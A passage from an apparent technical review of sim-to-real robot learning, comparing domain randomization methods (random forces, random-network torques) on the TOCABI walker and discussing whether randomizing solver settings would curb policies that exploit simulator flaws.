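Cha and colleagues tested policies on a difference outside the randomized ranges. In MuJoCo, they added a spring of 250 N·m per radian to each joint, although no policy had been trained with such springs. They compared standard randomization with two alternatives. One applied random forces and varied motor strength. The other, their own method, used a small neural network with random weights to turn the robot's state into extra joint torques of up to 50 N·m. Each training rollout got a new network, and half of the simulated robots received no disturbance. The table gives the average speed in metres per second for a commanded speed of 0.8.

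| Condition in MuJoCo | Standard randomization | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal joints | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Joint damping and friction at their limits | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Added joint springs | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

With the springs, two of the three policies trained with standard randomization fell, and the third made no progress. Cha and colleagues explain why by rewriting the equations of motion. Changing a mass or damping value has the same effect as adding a torque to each joint, but the simulator's equations restrict the form of that torque. No choice of mass, damping or ground friction pulls a joint back towards a particular angle as a spring does. A random network can produce a torque closer to the spring's. At a bend of 0.2 radians (11°), the spring's torque is 50 N·m, the most the networks could add in training.

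The ranking was the same on soft, rough ground with altered feet. All three policies with standard randomization fell within six seconds, and two of the three trained with random forces fell within a minute. The three trained with random networks kept walking, at an average of 0.47 m/s. On hardware, every method worked on a laboratory floor, but random networks were the only method whose policies all stayed upright on a 6 cm thick gym mat.

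Springy joints and soft ground are modelling gaps, so these tests measure how well a policy performs under unfamiliar conditions, not whether it exploits a flaw. Random torques might disrupt an exploit that depends on exact timing. But the contact solver stayed the same throughout training, and an exploit would have earned its full reward in the half of the simulated robots that had no disturbances.

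### Randomizing the numerical settings

The algebra suggests a more direct approach, randomizing whatever controls the error. Training could randomly vary the physics step, the number of solver passes, the contact softness or the cap on separation speed. In the invented results above, the stamping robot averages 7.8 m over the three step sizes and the walker averages 9.8 m, so training on all three would favor walking.

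The thrower averages 11.4 m over the same step sizes, far more than the 1.6 m it managed at the original step, so randomizing the step would make its exploit more attractive. Muratore and colleagues contrast domain randomization, which considers the whole range of values, with robust control, which is designed for the worst case. Scoring each policy by its worst result over the three step sizes would avoid the problem, because the thrower would score 1.6 m and rank below a legitimate throw of 3 m. However, worst-case training can produce very cautious policies.

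Training equally at time steps of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 ms takes 2.3 times as many physics steps as training at 5 ms alone. Cha and colleagues note that simulators often don't allow changes to contact softness during training. Running separate groups of scenes with different settings, as Lei and colleagues did with whole engines, would avoid this problem. None of these studies measured whether randomizing numerical settings reduces exploits, although testing this would need only a known flaw and two training runs.

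### Caution and altered tasks

A policy trained to handle a wide range of conditions may not perform very well in any of them. Standard randomization may have had this effect on TOCABI, since the policies trained with it averaged only 0.42 m/s with normal joints when the command was 0.8 m/s. The evidence is mixed, because all three methods followed commands about equally well in Cha and colleagues' separate test of ordinary walking. In Jakobi and colleagues' simulations, doubling the noise lowered the average behaviour score from 6 to 4.8 for avoiding obstacles and from 6.8 to 5.8 for seeking light.

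Randomizing contact settings can change the task itself. If the softness range is wide enough, a robot meant for hard floors spends part of its training on floors as soft as a mattress. In a peg task with half a millimetre of clearance, a contact soft enough to allow 1 mm of overlap rewards the behaviour the engineers want to discourage. Tang and colleagues chose not to randomize the dynamics when they trained their peg-inserting arm, and it still succeeded in most of its hardware trials.
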